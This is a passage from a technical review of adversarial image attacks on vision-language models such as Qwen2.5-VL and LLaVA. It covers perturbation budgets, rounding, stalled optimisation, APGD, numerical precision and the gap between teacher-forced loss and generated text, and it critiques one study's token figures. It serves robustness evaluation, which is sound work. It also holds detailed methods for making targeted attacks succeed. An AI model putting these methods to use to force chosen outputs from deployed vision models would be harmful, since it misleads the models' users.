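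The choice of which features to match also mattered about as much as the budget. Qwen3-VL's language model receives one main set of visual tokens and three extra sets. At 4/255, the strict rate was 12.6% when matching only the main set, 38.2% when matching all four, and 50.1% when matching only the three extra sets. Doubling the budget to 8/255 raised the rate for all four sets to 64.4%. A success rate at 4/255 therefore depends on the loss used as much as on the model.

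At a budget of 1/255, the token-matching attack met the strict definition on 35.9% of 128 short video clips and made the model report the target on 70.3%, but it achieved almost no complete replacements on photographs. The clips and photographs come from different datasets, which may explain part of the difference. The number of visual tokens probably doesn't explain it, because at 2/255 the strict rate stayed between 55% and 63% as sampling more frames raised the number of tokens from 896 to 4,480.

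Some researchers give partial credit for intermediate answers instead of reporting them separately, which can hide how rare full success is. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) computed perturbations on a public CLIP model and tested them on other models at 8/255. It scored an answer as 1 if it matched the target, 0.5 if it didn't match but was unrelated to the original image, and 0 otherwise. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average score was 14.5%, and 28.4% of answers scored above 0. If all of those answers had scored 0.5, the average would have been 14.2%. Each full match adds another 0.5, so the remaining 0.3 percentage points imply that only about 0.6% of answers matched the target.

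Scoring also needs a clear rule for near misses. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to hide objects from LLaVA, one version of which made the model confuse related things, such as a lionfish and a sea anemone. In their test, Zhang and colleagues accept a synonym of the target's name but not a broader or narrower term, so "bird" would fail if the target were a hen.

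### Larger budgets and visible damage

Raising the perturbation limit above 8/255 does little to improve attacks computed on one model and tested on another. Zhao and colleagues tried limits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64 out of 255 on UniDiffuser, a model that both captions and generates images. As the limit rose, the captions stopped getting closer to the target, but the image kept getting worse. They measured the damage to the image with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, and recommended 8/255 as a compromise.

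Xie and colleagues found nearly flat results on five models. The scores below give the similarity between each model's answers and the target texts, multiplied by 100:

| Model | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 44.2 | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.5 |
| SmallCap | 48.1 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 68.0 |
| UniDiffuser | 40.2 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.6 | 48.7 | 48.7 | 49.3 |
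| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.3 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 46.0 |

They conclude that the attack improves as the perturbation budget grows, but no model's score rose by more than 0.8 points. The scores changed little for different reasons. On ViECap, the attack was already close to complete success at 8/255, so a larger budget could add little. On the LLaVA models, it barely worked at any budget, probably because the public CLIP model was a poor surrogate for them, as in the earlier tests by Zhao and colleagues.

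How an attack divides its perturbation budget can also matter. Zhao and colleagues fixed the total at 8 levels and split it between perturbations computed on a public model and changes found by querying the tested model. A combination worked better than using all 8 levels for either method alone.

The ℓ∞ limit is also an imperfect measure of visibility. A change of 20 levels may be invisible in grass or fur but noticeable in a clear sky. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tried to hide a chosen object from the model using limits of 20/255, 0.2 and no limit. They report how often the model still detected the object and the structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) between the original and perturbed images.

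| Limit | BLIP-2: object detected | BLIP-2: SSIM | InstructBLIP: object detected | InstructBLIP: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/255 | 30.8% | 0.938 | 39.6% | 0.937 |
| 0.2 (51/255) | 12.2% | 0.804 | 7.9% | 0.638 |
| None | 6.1% | 0.893 | 10.5% | 0.864 |

On BLIP-2, the limit of 0.2 hid the object less often than no limit did and left the image looking less like the original. On InstructBLIP, the same limit hid the object slightly better but damaged the image much more. The researchers suggest that a generous fixed limit leads the search to poor solutions, with conspicuous changes in flat areas.

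InstructBLIP's lower detection rate at 0.2 must also come from the search, since limiting the perturbation's size can't make the best perturbation stronger. The unlimited attack also stopped once the model no longer detected the object, which may have kept its changes small. Evaluators should report a measure of visible damage alongside ε, especially above about 16/255.

### Rounding to whole brightness levels

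Saved images usually store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many attacks treat pixels as continuous and round them at the end. FGSM needs no rounding if its budget is a whole number of these levels. Neither does PGD if it starts from the original image and its step size and budget are whole numbers of levels. Raw-gradient steps, random starting points and steps of half a level all produce fractions.

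Rounding has the greatest effect at 1/255, where each stored value has only three options. It can move a value by up to half a level, which is half of the budget at 1/255 but only a sixteenth of it at 8/255. Even at 1/255, the 602,112 values in the Qwen2.5-VL example allow so many possible images that the count has about 287,000 digits.

In the invented example with a gradient sum of 3,000, rounding every pixel by half a level would lose the attack about 6 nats, but only if every rounding error worked against it. In practice the errors mostly cancel, so rounding is mainly a risk to attacks that have only just succeeded. *Walking on the Edge (2019)* reports that, for image classifiers, rounding made almost no difference to attacks with large perturbations but sometimes returned an image to the correct class when the attack had stopped just past the decision boundary.

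The text-loss attack by Zhang and colleagues stops at the first image for which every target token is the model's top choice. This check uses the unrounded image, so the researchers saved each image with whole-number pixels before asking the model any questions. They warn that passing the check doesn't guarantee success.

An attacker can recover some of the attack strength lost to rounding. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks (2016)* describes rounding to the nearest level and then, if necessary, changing one pixel at a time to restore the attack. *DMS (2024)* uses the gradient to choose the direction of rounding. If a targeted attack leaves a pixel at 103.4 and raising it would lower the loss on the target, ordinary rounding gives 103, but rounding by the gradient gives 104, provided that 104 is within the budget.

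Rounding can also push a change slightly over the limit. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of 12.75 levels, which rounds to 13. To stay within the budget, the attacker has to limit the change to 12 levels.

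## Why short runs stall

An attack that fails may have needed more steps, or it may have stalled, meaning that its loss stopped improving even though a better image exists within the perturbation budget. Extra steps rarely fix a stalled run, and the right remedy depends on why it stalled.

### Unfinished runs

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) proposes a test for unfinished runs. The evaluator records the best loss so far at each step. If the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement, the attack was still making progress when it ended. The researchers applied the test to a defended image classifier that its developers had evaluated with only ten steps of PGD, and found that every run was unfinished. The classifier's accuracy was 48% after ten steps and zero after 100.

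A ten-step window is too short to judge whether many attacks on VLMs have converged. If the loss falls at a steady rate over n steps, the last ten contribute 10/n of the improvement. In a steady run of more than 1,000 steps, that is less than 1%, so the attack looks finished while the loss is still falling. For example, a 5,000-step run that steadily lowers the target's loss from 60 nats to 30 gains only 0.06 nats in its last ten steps, or 0.2% of the total. Using the last tenth of the run as the window would avoid this mistake.

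In *Break the Visual Perception* (2024), an attack on LLaVA's visual tokens generally improved with more iterations, but the gains shrank after 800. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses 5,000 steps for targeted attacks on LLaVA. Schlarmann and Hein stopped their main targeted tests at 500 steps, so the failures in those tests don't show that the attack had stalled.

### Saturated probabilities

Cross-entropy can produce a gradient close to zero when the model is very confident. At each token position, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits z into probabilities:

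pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j)

Write y for the token in the reference text. The gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + (the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over all other tokens i)

Because the probabilities add up to 1, this equals

∇L = the sum of pᵢ(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y) over all other tokens i

In an untargeted attack, y is the correct token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.999999, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.000001. The loss gradient is then about a million times smaller than the differences between the logit gradients, even if a small pixel perturbation would change the logits a lot.

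In a targeted attack, y is the target token, which usually starts with a very low probability. If the model gives almost all the probability to some other token c, the gradient is close to ∇z_c − ∇z_y, and no small factor scales it down. The gradient vanishes only as the target's probability approaches 1, when the attack has nearly succeeded at that position. Saturation can therefore explain why an untargeted attack fails to start, but not why a targeted attack stops halfway. When the target has several tokens, saturation helps a little, because tokens with probability near 1 contribute almost nothing to the gradient and its direction depends mainly on the remaining tokens.

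An untargeted attack is less likely to stall on a caption than on a one-word answer such as "yes", because a single uncertain word in the caption is enough to produce a useful gradient. Stalling is also more likely when the attacker uses the model's own answer as the reference text, since each of those tokens is already the model's most likely choice at its position.

A sign step works however small the gradient is, unless it is exactly zero. In 32-bit precision, p_y − 1 rounds to zero once the correct token leads by about 17 nats. The other tokens' probabilities round to zero at a lead of roughly 90 to 100 nats, or sooner if backpropagation multiplies them by other small numbers.

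In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR10 classifier. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, which doesn't change any of its decisions, and attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was exactly zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits made the same attack much more effective.

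Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compared several losses on the same classifier, again with 100 steps of PGD:

| Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 79.1% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 45.1% |
| Difference between two logits | 40.1% |
| Cross-entropy with rescaled logits | 40.1% |
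| Combination of attacks, at least 4,900 steps | 39.8% |

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is Croce and Hein's proposed replacement for cross-entropy:

DLR = −(z_y − z_r) ÷ (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_r is the highest logit among the wrong labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. If the correct label has a logit of 20 and the next two have 12 and 10, the DLR is −8 ÷ 10, or −0.8. Multiplying every logit by ten reduces the combined probability of the wrong labels from about 0.0004 to about 10⁻³⁵, but leaves the DLR at −0.8. For a targeted attack, Croce and Hein replace z_r with the target's logit and z₃ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. An attack on a VLM could apply either version at each token position.

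DLR can weaken an attack when a classifier's scores are nearly identical, because DLR's denominator becomes extremely small. Pintor and colleagues tested a classifier whose scores were often this close, and Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR.

Yu and colleagues keep cross-entropy but rescale the logits at every step, dividing them by the current gap between the top two and then multiplying by a factor t. If t is too large, the probabilities saturate again, and if it is too small, the whole gradient shrinks. With only two labels, the gradient is largest at t ≈ 1.28.

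Near-total failure of cross-entropy was rare in their tests. On the other 14 CIFAR10 classifiers they attacked under an ℓ∞ limit, rescaling lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 3.2 percentage points. The researchers attribute the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That explanation is convincing for the classifier in the table but less so for the smaller gains, because rescaling also changes how much weight each wrong label receives, which would change the attack's direction even with exact arithmetic.

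When saturation is the cause, the loss on the correct answer stays near zero from the first step and many gradient entries are exactly zero. A better step size doesn't help. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left Croce and Hein's CIFAR10 classifier at 79.7% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues observed the same failure on a classifier trained with defensive distillation, which had made it extremely confident. Auto-PGD left that classifier's accuracy at 99% with cross-entropy but reduced it to zero with the DLR loss.

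### A flat starting point

The untargeted feature attacks described earlier have a zero gradient at the original image, however confident the model is. Let f be the image encoder and D the squared distance between the features of the perturbed and original images:

D(δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

∇D(δ) = 2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x))

The matrix J contains the rate at which each feature changes with each pixel. When δ is zero, the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is too. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD would return the original image after any number of steps. Cosine similarity has the same problem because it is at its maximum of 1 when the two images are identical. An attack towards another image's features avoids this because the distance to the target does not start at its minimum.

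Zini and colleagues escape the flat point by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or about one four-thousandth of a brightness level. Near the original image, the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJδ, so this noise produces a very small gradient. A sign step uses only the gradient's sign, not its size, so it immediately moves each pixel by α.

The pseudocode from Zini and colleagues describes a raw-gradient step, which starts out tiny and grows with the perturbation. Growing the perturbation from 10⁻⁶ to 0.05 takes 16 steps if each step doubles it, but about 114 if each step adds only 10%, which is more than twice as many steps as they used. Their untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time, so most runs evidently left the flat region quickly enough.

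If the attack starts without any noise, the feature distance stays at exactly zero, and if it starts with very little, the distance may stay near zero for many steps and then rise suddenly. Starting from random noise that fills the whole perturbation budget avoids this delay.

### A fixed step size

Suppose a pixel's best value is 0.6ε above its original value and each step moves it by 0.5ε. The pixel's offset from its original value goes from zero to 0.5ε and then to 1.0ε. The gradient now has the opposite sign, so the offset returns to 0.5ε and keeps alternating between these two values. The pixel never gets closer than 0.1ε to its best value, however many steps the attack takes.

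Reducing the step size lets the pixel get closer to its best value. With half the step size, the pixel moves from 0.5ε to 0.75ε, which is slightly worse than staying put. After another halving, it moves from 0.5ε to 0.625ε, which is 0.025ε from the best value. Using small steps from the start would also work, but the attack would take longer to move across the perturbation budget.

The loss curve may look almost flat while pixels oscillate, because a real image has hundreds of thousands of them alternating at different times. A single pixel would produce a regular zigzag. More direct evidence of oscillation is that many gradient entries change sign at every step.

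An alternating run may also find a successful adversarial image and then move away from it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded. In the original evaluation of one defended classifier, 23% of images were counted as failures for this reason, although the attack had succeeded at an earlier step.

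### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to choose the step size during the run. The user sets only the number of steps. The attack starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to move a pixel from one edge of its allowed range to the other. Each update has two parts:

z = clip(x_k + α × sign(g))

x_{k+1} = clip(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}))

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second combines three quarters of that step with a quarter of the previous movement, which provides momentum. "Clip" keeps each pixel within the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.

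At scheduled checkpoints, the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
2. The algorithm didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. For example, if the loss rises for three steps and then falls back on the fourth, exactly 75% of the steps succeed but the attack makes no progress. After each halving, the run restarts from the best image found so far. For a targeted attack, the same rules apply with the sign of the loss reversed.

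The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each following interval is shorter by 3% of the run, down to a minimum of 6%. A 100-step run therefore has eight checkpoints:

| Checkpoint (step) | 22 | 41 | 57 | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible step size afterwards | ε | ε/2 | ε/4 | ε/8 | ε/16 | ε/32 | ε/64 | ε/128 |

APGD takes large early steps to explore the perturbation budget and smaller later steps to refine the best result. Its step-size schedule scales with the length of the run, so the first 100 steps of a 500-step run differ from a complete 100-step run. At step 100, the longer run has not reached its first checkpoint and is still taking steps of 2ε. An APGD curve may also flatten near the end because the steps have become small, so a plateau doesn't prove that a longer run would fail.

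Croce and Hein first compared APGD to PGD with momentum on adversarially trained classifiers of digits and small photographs. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. Its loss tended to level off below the best achievable value at every step size. APGD reached a higher loss at every run length they tried, from 25 steps to 1,000.

They then tested 43 classifiers with 100 steps and five restarts. The table compares APGD with the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest, PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. It gives the average accuracy under attack, where lower means a stronger attack:

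| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Difference between two logits | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

APGD's average advantage was less than two percentage points, while switching its loss from cross-entropy to DLR gained more than five. APGD's main benefit is that its step size doesn't need tuning for each model. The best step size varied widely between classifiers, yet APGD with cross-entropy beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43.

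APGD's gain over PGD can be larger on a VLM. In a comparison by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a model's caption score under APGD was less than half its score under PGD, although their PGD may have used a poor step size.

APGD is still commonly used to test VLMs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses 100 steps of it, along with a stronger combination of APGD attacks. But a single APGD attack can be far from the worst case. In *SmoothShift* (2026), APGD at 4/255 reduced an undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on VQAv2 from 76.4% to 30.3%. In *Robust CLIP*, a combination of APGD attacks with the same budget reduced it to zero. The combination used several reference answers for each question and added targeted attacks, so the 30% accuracy remaining in *SmoothShift* is poor evidence of robustness.

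### Local optima and uneven surfaces

A run can also stop at a local optimum, an image that small changes cannot improve even though a better one exists further away. Removing the limit on the perturbation is one way to detect this, because a successful image then exists. If the gradient attack still fails, the failure is due to the search.

Pintor and colleagues ran APGD with no limit on perturbation size against six published robust classifiers, using ten images for each. The attack failed on at least two images for every classifier, and on all ten for one of them. Ten images are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the results show that gradient attacks can get stuck on models trained for robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated runs on the same image ended with similar losses, but all of those runs could still have missed a better optimum that is hard to reach.

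Random restarts help when some starting points lead to success and others don't. If each run independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is about 65%. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) notes that restarts benefit most attacks, especially on models trained for robustness, because they explore more of the input space.

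Restarts help much less if each run is too short. On OpenFlamingo, ten steps of a targeted attack never produced the exact target caption, while 100 steps sometimes did. Ten restarts of ten steps would probably achieve almost nothing, despite using about as much compute as the 100-step run.

Some loss surfaces are so uneven that the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the loss a short distance away. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues measure the loss at 100 random points very close to the image. If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, they treat the gradient as unreliable.

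One remedy is to average the gradient over many nearby points. On a classifier with a very noisy loss, APGD reduced accuracy to 35% with cross-entropy and 28% with DLR. PGD reduced it to 9% when it averaged over 2,000 points, took more steps and kept the best image. Averaging this way on a VLM would take a huge amount of compute, since a 500-step attack would need a million backward passes.

Momentum has a similar effect with almost no extra computation, because it averages gradients over successive steps. With a factor of 0.9, the direction reflects roughly the last ten gradients. These come from different images, so the average can be out of date if the true direction changes quickly. Momentum also can't move the search out of a wide flat region, because all the recent gradients there are close to zero.

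Large steps are another option on very uneven loss surfaces. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best step size was mostly 2ε on the models where fixed-step PGD clearly beat APGD, but 2ε did worse than smaller steps on most other models. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps work as a kind of random search, guided only loosely by the gradient.

There is little direct evidence about the loss surface for captioning and question-answering attacks on VLMs. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that cross-entropy on a fixed string can produce a loss surface with sharp fluctuations and scattered minima. Such a surface could trap other attacks that require an exact string, but the surface for an ordinary caption may be different. In the OpenFlamingo results, most of the images for which the attack failed at 100 steps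 yielded the exact caption within 5,000 steps of the same method, which suggests that local optima were not the main obstacle there.

### Numerical precision

VLMs often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that halves the memory needed for 32-bit numbers. It stores only about two to three significant decimal digits. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/256 apart, almost exactly one brightness level on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. If an attack stores the image in this format and takes steps of a quarter of a level (0.25/255), the result depends on how bright the pixel is:

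| Pixel value | Brightness levels | Gap between bfloat16 values | Effect of a quarter-level step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 128–255 | 1/256 | None, because rounding restores the old value |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 64–127 | 1/512 | About twice the intended movement |
| 0.125 to 0.25 | 32–63 | 1/1024 | About the intended movement |

A pixel at 0.7 would never move, even after thousands of steps in the same direction, while darker pixels in the same image would move. The loss might improve at first and then level off, as if the attack had reached a local optimum. To detect the problem, an evaluator can compare the stored image before and after a step and count the unchanged pixels that have a non-zero gradient and are not at a limit.

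The same rounding can undo the tiny noise that starts an untargeted feature attack. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 0.7 in bfloat16 gives 0.7 again, so the gradient remains zero.

The simplest remedy is to store the perturbation and add it to the image in single precision. The model may still round its input, but the small steps add up until they change the rounded value. Developers who train models in 16-bit formats face the same problem when they update the weights. *Collage* (2024) describes a standard solution, Kahan summation, which keeps the part of each update lost to rounding in a separate variable until it is large enough to change the weight. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) also considers stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average. With this method, a pixel at 0.7 taking quarter-level steps would move by a full level on about one step in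 four.

Precision also affects the gradient. Bfloat16 covers almost the same range of magnitudes as single precision, so it can represent very small gradients. Float16, the other common 16-bit format, has finer spacing between 0.5 and 1 but rounds numbers below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. An attack in float16 can move pixels by a quarter of a level, but its gradient may round to zero. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass can prevent this without changing the sign of any gradient entry.

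Sign steps do not correct for a gradient that is large enough but wrong. If the gradient entries and their errors are normally distributed, a sign step's actual gain is its predicted gain multiplied by the cosine similarity between the computed and true gradients. For a predicted gain of 12 nats, the actual gain is about 10.8 nats at a similarity of 0.9 and about 0.24 nats at 0.02.

Errors of this size do occur. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) compares gradients computed in bfloat16 and single precision on three recent models, using prompts that contained medical scans. In Gemma-4-12B, the median cosine similarities were 0.02 and 0.01 in the two lowest layers and at least 0.98 in layers 4 to 6. Similarity ranged across layers from 0.08 to 0.96 in Gemma-4-E4B and from 0.67 to 0.93 in Qwen3.8-27B. Short text prompts caused milder errors in Gemma-4-12B, with a median similarity of about 0.7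 in the lowest layer, but these prompts were also a tenth as long as the image prompts.

These measurements were taken in the language model's layers, not at the pixels. But a text-loss attack backpropagates through the same layers, so its gradient on Gemma-4-12B in bfloat16 could be little more than noise. The backward pass is also ill-conditioned, which turns small numerical errors into large gradient errors. Single precision reduces the initial errors but doesn't remove the amplification. A feature loss that stops at the image encoder would avoid these layers.

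*Robust CLIP* saves computation by using higher precision selectively. The researchers first attack every image at half precision, running 100 steps of APGD for each of several reference texts. They drop an image from further attacks once the model's score on it falls below a threshold, and attack the rest at single precision. They report that the higher precision makes the attack stronger but requires more computation, so an image that has withstood only the half-precision attacks has not yet been tested thoroughly.

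## When the loss is low but the target text does not appear

An attack can also fail despite a low final loss. The attack computes the loss under teacher forcing, but success depends on what the model generates freely. For greedy decoding, we can calculate exactly how low the loss must be to guarantee the target text.

### The ln 2 guarantee

Suppose a target has K tokens with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_K. The probability of the whole target is

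p(y | x) = e^(−(ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_K))

If the losses on the target tokens add up to less than ln 2, or about 0.693, the probability of the whole target text is above one half. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so each of them must also be above one half. This makes the first target token more likely than any alternative, so greedy decoding picks it. The model then has the same context as under teacher forcing, so it picks the second target token too, and so on to the end.

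Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CODEBLOCK*, prove the same bound for models that write code, starting from a decoding failure. Until greedy decoding picks its first wrong token, the context is the same as in teacher forcing. The wrong token must be at least as probable as the right one, so the right one has a probability of at most one half and a loss of at least ln 2. Every failure under greedy decoding can therefore be detected from the teacher-forced losses, provided nothing else differs between the two runs.

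Attack software often reports the average loss per token instead of the total. The average that guarantees the target is ln 2 divided by K, so it shrinks as the target gets longer:

| Tokens in the target | Average loss must be below | Lowest probability one token can have if the average is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.231 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.058 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.035 | 0.0045% |

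The last column assumes that the model is certain of all the other tokens. An average loss of 0.5 over a 20-token target may look like convergence even when the target contains one token that the model would almost never write.

The limit of one half can't be relaxed if only the total loss is known. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves this by constructing models for which greedy decoding doesn't produce the most probable text. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.55 as the first word and "A" a probability of 0.45. After "A" it always completes the target, while after "The" the probability is split evenly among many continuations. The target is the most probable text, with a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.80, but greedy decoding starts with "The" and never produces the target.

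An attack can succeed even when its loss is above the limit. If each of 20 target tokens has a probability of 40% and its closest rival has 30%, the average loss is 0.92, but greedy decoding still produces the whole target. An evaluator can instead check whether each target token ranks first at its position. Zhang and colleagues stop their text-loss attack once this condition is met, because they found that further optimisation made the model's language worse.

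The guarantee covers only the tokens included in the loss. If the loss omits the token that ends a reply, the model may write the target and then continue. The output would still contain the target but would fail a test that requires the whole reply to match.

### One bad token in a good average

Suppose the first token of a 20-token target has a probability of 1% and the 19 later tokens have 99% each. The first token adds 4.61 to the total loss and the others add 0.19 combined, so the average loss per token is 0.24. This is much lower than the 0.92 in the previous example, but here the attack fails at the first word.

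Early tokens are especially likely to cause this problem because the model predicts them with little or none of the target text as context. *AmpleGCG* (2024) reports the same pattern in attacks on text models, where the average loss was low while the loss on the first target token stayed high.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on supplied text and having it generate from its own output. According to *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), errors accumulate as a model writes, and perplexity, which is computed from the average loss, doesn't capture this. Accumulation matters if the target is a topic, since a reply may drift away from it or come back to it. If the target is an exact string, the attack fails at the first wrong token, before errors can accumulate, so accumulation can't explain the failure.

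Cross-entropy also keeps falling as tokens that are already correct become more probable. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, describe this problem in attacks on speech recognition. If the target is "ABCD" and the system already transcribes "ABCX", the attack only needs to turn the "X" into a "D", but the optimiser also raises the probability of the "A".

One solution is a loss that ignores tokens once they are safely ahead. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, use this version for image captions:

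loss = the sum over all positions of max(−κ, highest other logit − target logit)

The constant κ is a safety margin. When the target token leads by more than κ, its term contributes nothing to the gradient, so the optimiser works only on the remaining tokens. With κ = 1, the attack produced the chosen caption for 95.8% of images on Show-and-Tell, an early captioning network. Using ordinary log-probability as the loss gave similar results.

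Carlini and Wagner gained more from the change, reducing the average distortion from −31 to −38 decibels, which makes the added sound's amplitude a little less than half as large. They used a similar loss and gave each character its own weight, because a single weight had to be large enough for the hardest character. However, the new recordings worked reliably only with greedy decoding. With beam search, which keeps several candidate transcriptions at once, the output was often closer to the target than to the original phrase but did not match the target exactly. An attack that stops as soon as each target token scores highest has little margin if the decoding method changes.

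A low loss can also correspond to an output the model cannot produce. Chen and colleagues tried to make captions contain several keywords in any order, using a loss that was low if each keyword was close to being the top choice at some position. If "dog" and "cat" are the top two choices for the second word, the loss is very small, but only one of them can appear there. They fixed this by preventing two keywords from sharing a position. They also ran the captioner regularly during the attack and used its latest caption as the context for the loss, which kept the loss closer to what the model would write.

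### A low-loss attack on Qwen2.5-VL

In October 2026, Arokiaraj and colleagues reported that an attack could reduce the teacher-forced loss on a target to almost zero while the model kept describing the original image correctly. They attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B in bfloat16, using 200 COCO photographs and the three-token target "A coconut." The attack used a budget of 16/255, a momentum factor of 0.9, and a constant step size of 4/255, which is large enough to make pixels overshoot and cycle.

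The attack had two stages of 500 steps. In Stage 1, the researchers optimised the perturbation against the image encoder alone, with no text prompt. In Stage 2, they refined it through the whole model, with a captioning prompt and the target under teacher forcing. They then divided the images into three groups:

| Group | Stage 1 loss | "Coconut" in the model's free output | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
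| Susceptible | Below 0.5 | Yes | 38 |
| Low loss without the target | Below 0.5 | No | 9 |
| Resistant | 0.5 or higher | Not used to define the group | 153 |

Only nine images (4.5%) had a low loss and no coconut in the output. The 153 resistant images never reached the loss threshold, so they are failed optimisations by the study's definition. The study defines its groups using the Stage 1 loss, which was measured without a prompt, rather than the teacher-forced caption loss from Stage 2. The paper gives no formula for the Stage 1 loss, but if it is an average over the three tokens, the 0.5 threshold is more than twice the 0.231 needed for the guarantee.

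The researchers could not use simple properties such as texture to predict which images would be susceptible. The type of object was more informative, since the attack worked on 50% to 67% of images of trucks and trains but on no images of birds or beds.

Arokiaraj and colleagues then examined the target one token at a time. The attack was supposed to make "A" more likely as the first token, but it lowered its probability by 0.25 to 0.33 on average, depending on the group. They then supplied "A" and recorded where "coconut" ranked as the next token among the 152,064 in the vocabulary. It ranked 3,488th for every image, both before and after the attack. They call this an "architectural constant" and argue that a stronger or longer attack might not change it. In their account, the attack lowers the average loss by making the later tokens more likely, but fails completely on "coconut".

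### Problems with the token figures

The reported rank is incompatible with a loss near zero. If 3,487 tokens are at least as probable as "coconut", its probability is at most 1/3,488, so its loss is at least ln 3,488, or 8.16. Even if the model were certain of the other two tokens, the average loss over the three would be at least 2.72. The researchers most likely measured the loss and the rank in different contexts, perhaps with different prompts or at different positions. This is an inference from the published figures, and the paper doesn't discuss the conflict.

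The constant rank is also suspicious. Photographs of trucks, birds and beds should affect the probability of "coconut" at least slightly, and small changes are enough to reorder tokens in the middle of a large vocabulary. An identical rank for 200 photographs, clean and altered, would result if the image did not enter that computation at all. For instance, the code may have calculated the second token's probabilities from the text alone, though this is also an inference. The image evidently did affect the probability of "A", which changed under attack.

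The researchers could test this explanation by giving the model a photograph of a coconut, supplying "A" and recording the rank of "coconut" again. If it still ranked 3,488th, the measurement would be at fault. If its rank improved sharply, that would show that the image affects this step, and the constant rank in the main experiment would need another explanation.

Other results also indicate that an attack can probably override the model's language habits. "Coconut" appeared in the free output for 38 of the images, so it must have been the model's top choice at some point in those replies. The token-matching attack by Zhang and colleagues usually replaced the main object on this model with half the budget, though it used a different loss and more ordinary targets.

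### Does the language model suppress the attack?

Arokiaraj and colleagues also tried to locate where in the model the attack succeeds or fails. They used the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final output step to its intermediate vectors to show which tokens those vectors favour. They recorded the rank of "coconut" just after the projector and at the last of the language model's 28 layers. A negative change means that the attack moved "coconut" closer to first place:

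| Group | Rank after the projector | Change from clean image | Rank at the last layer | Change from clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (38 images) | 8,714 | −5,724 | 15,224 | −3,754 |
| Low loss without the target (9) | 10,258 | −2,274 | 17,172 | −3,232 |
| Resistant (50 of the 153) | 8,571 | −3,619 | 19,787 | +1,580 |

The attack moved all three groups towards the target at the projector. By the last layer, "coconut" ranked lower for the resistant images than without an attack. This reversal happened around layers 15 to 18. The researchers conclude that the encoder passes on a similarly altered signal for every image, and the language model then amplifies it for susceptible images and suppresses it for resistant ones.

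The table supports suppression better than amplification. For susceptible images, the change in rank shrank by about a third, from 5,724 places to 3,754, although the paper says it strengthened. It grew only in the group where the target did not appear. Ranks at different layers may not be directly comparable, but that would weaken the claim of amplification too.

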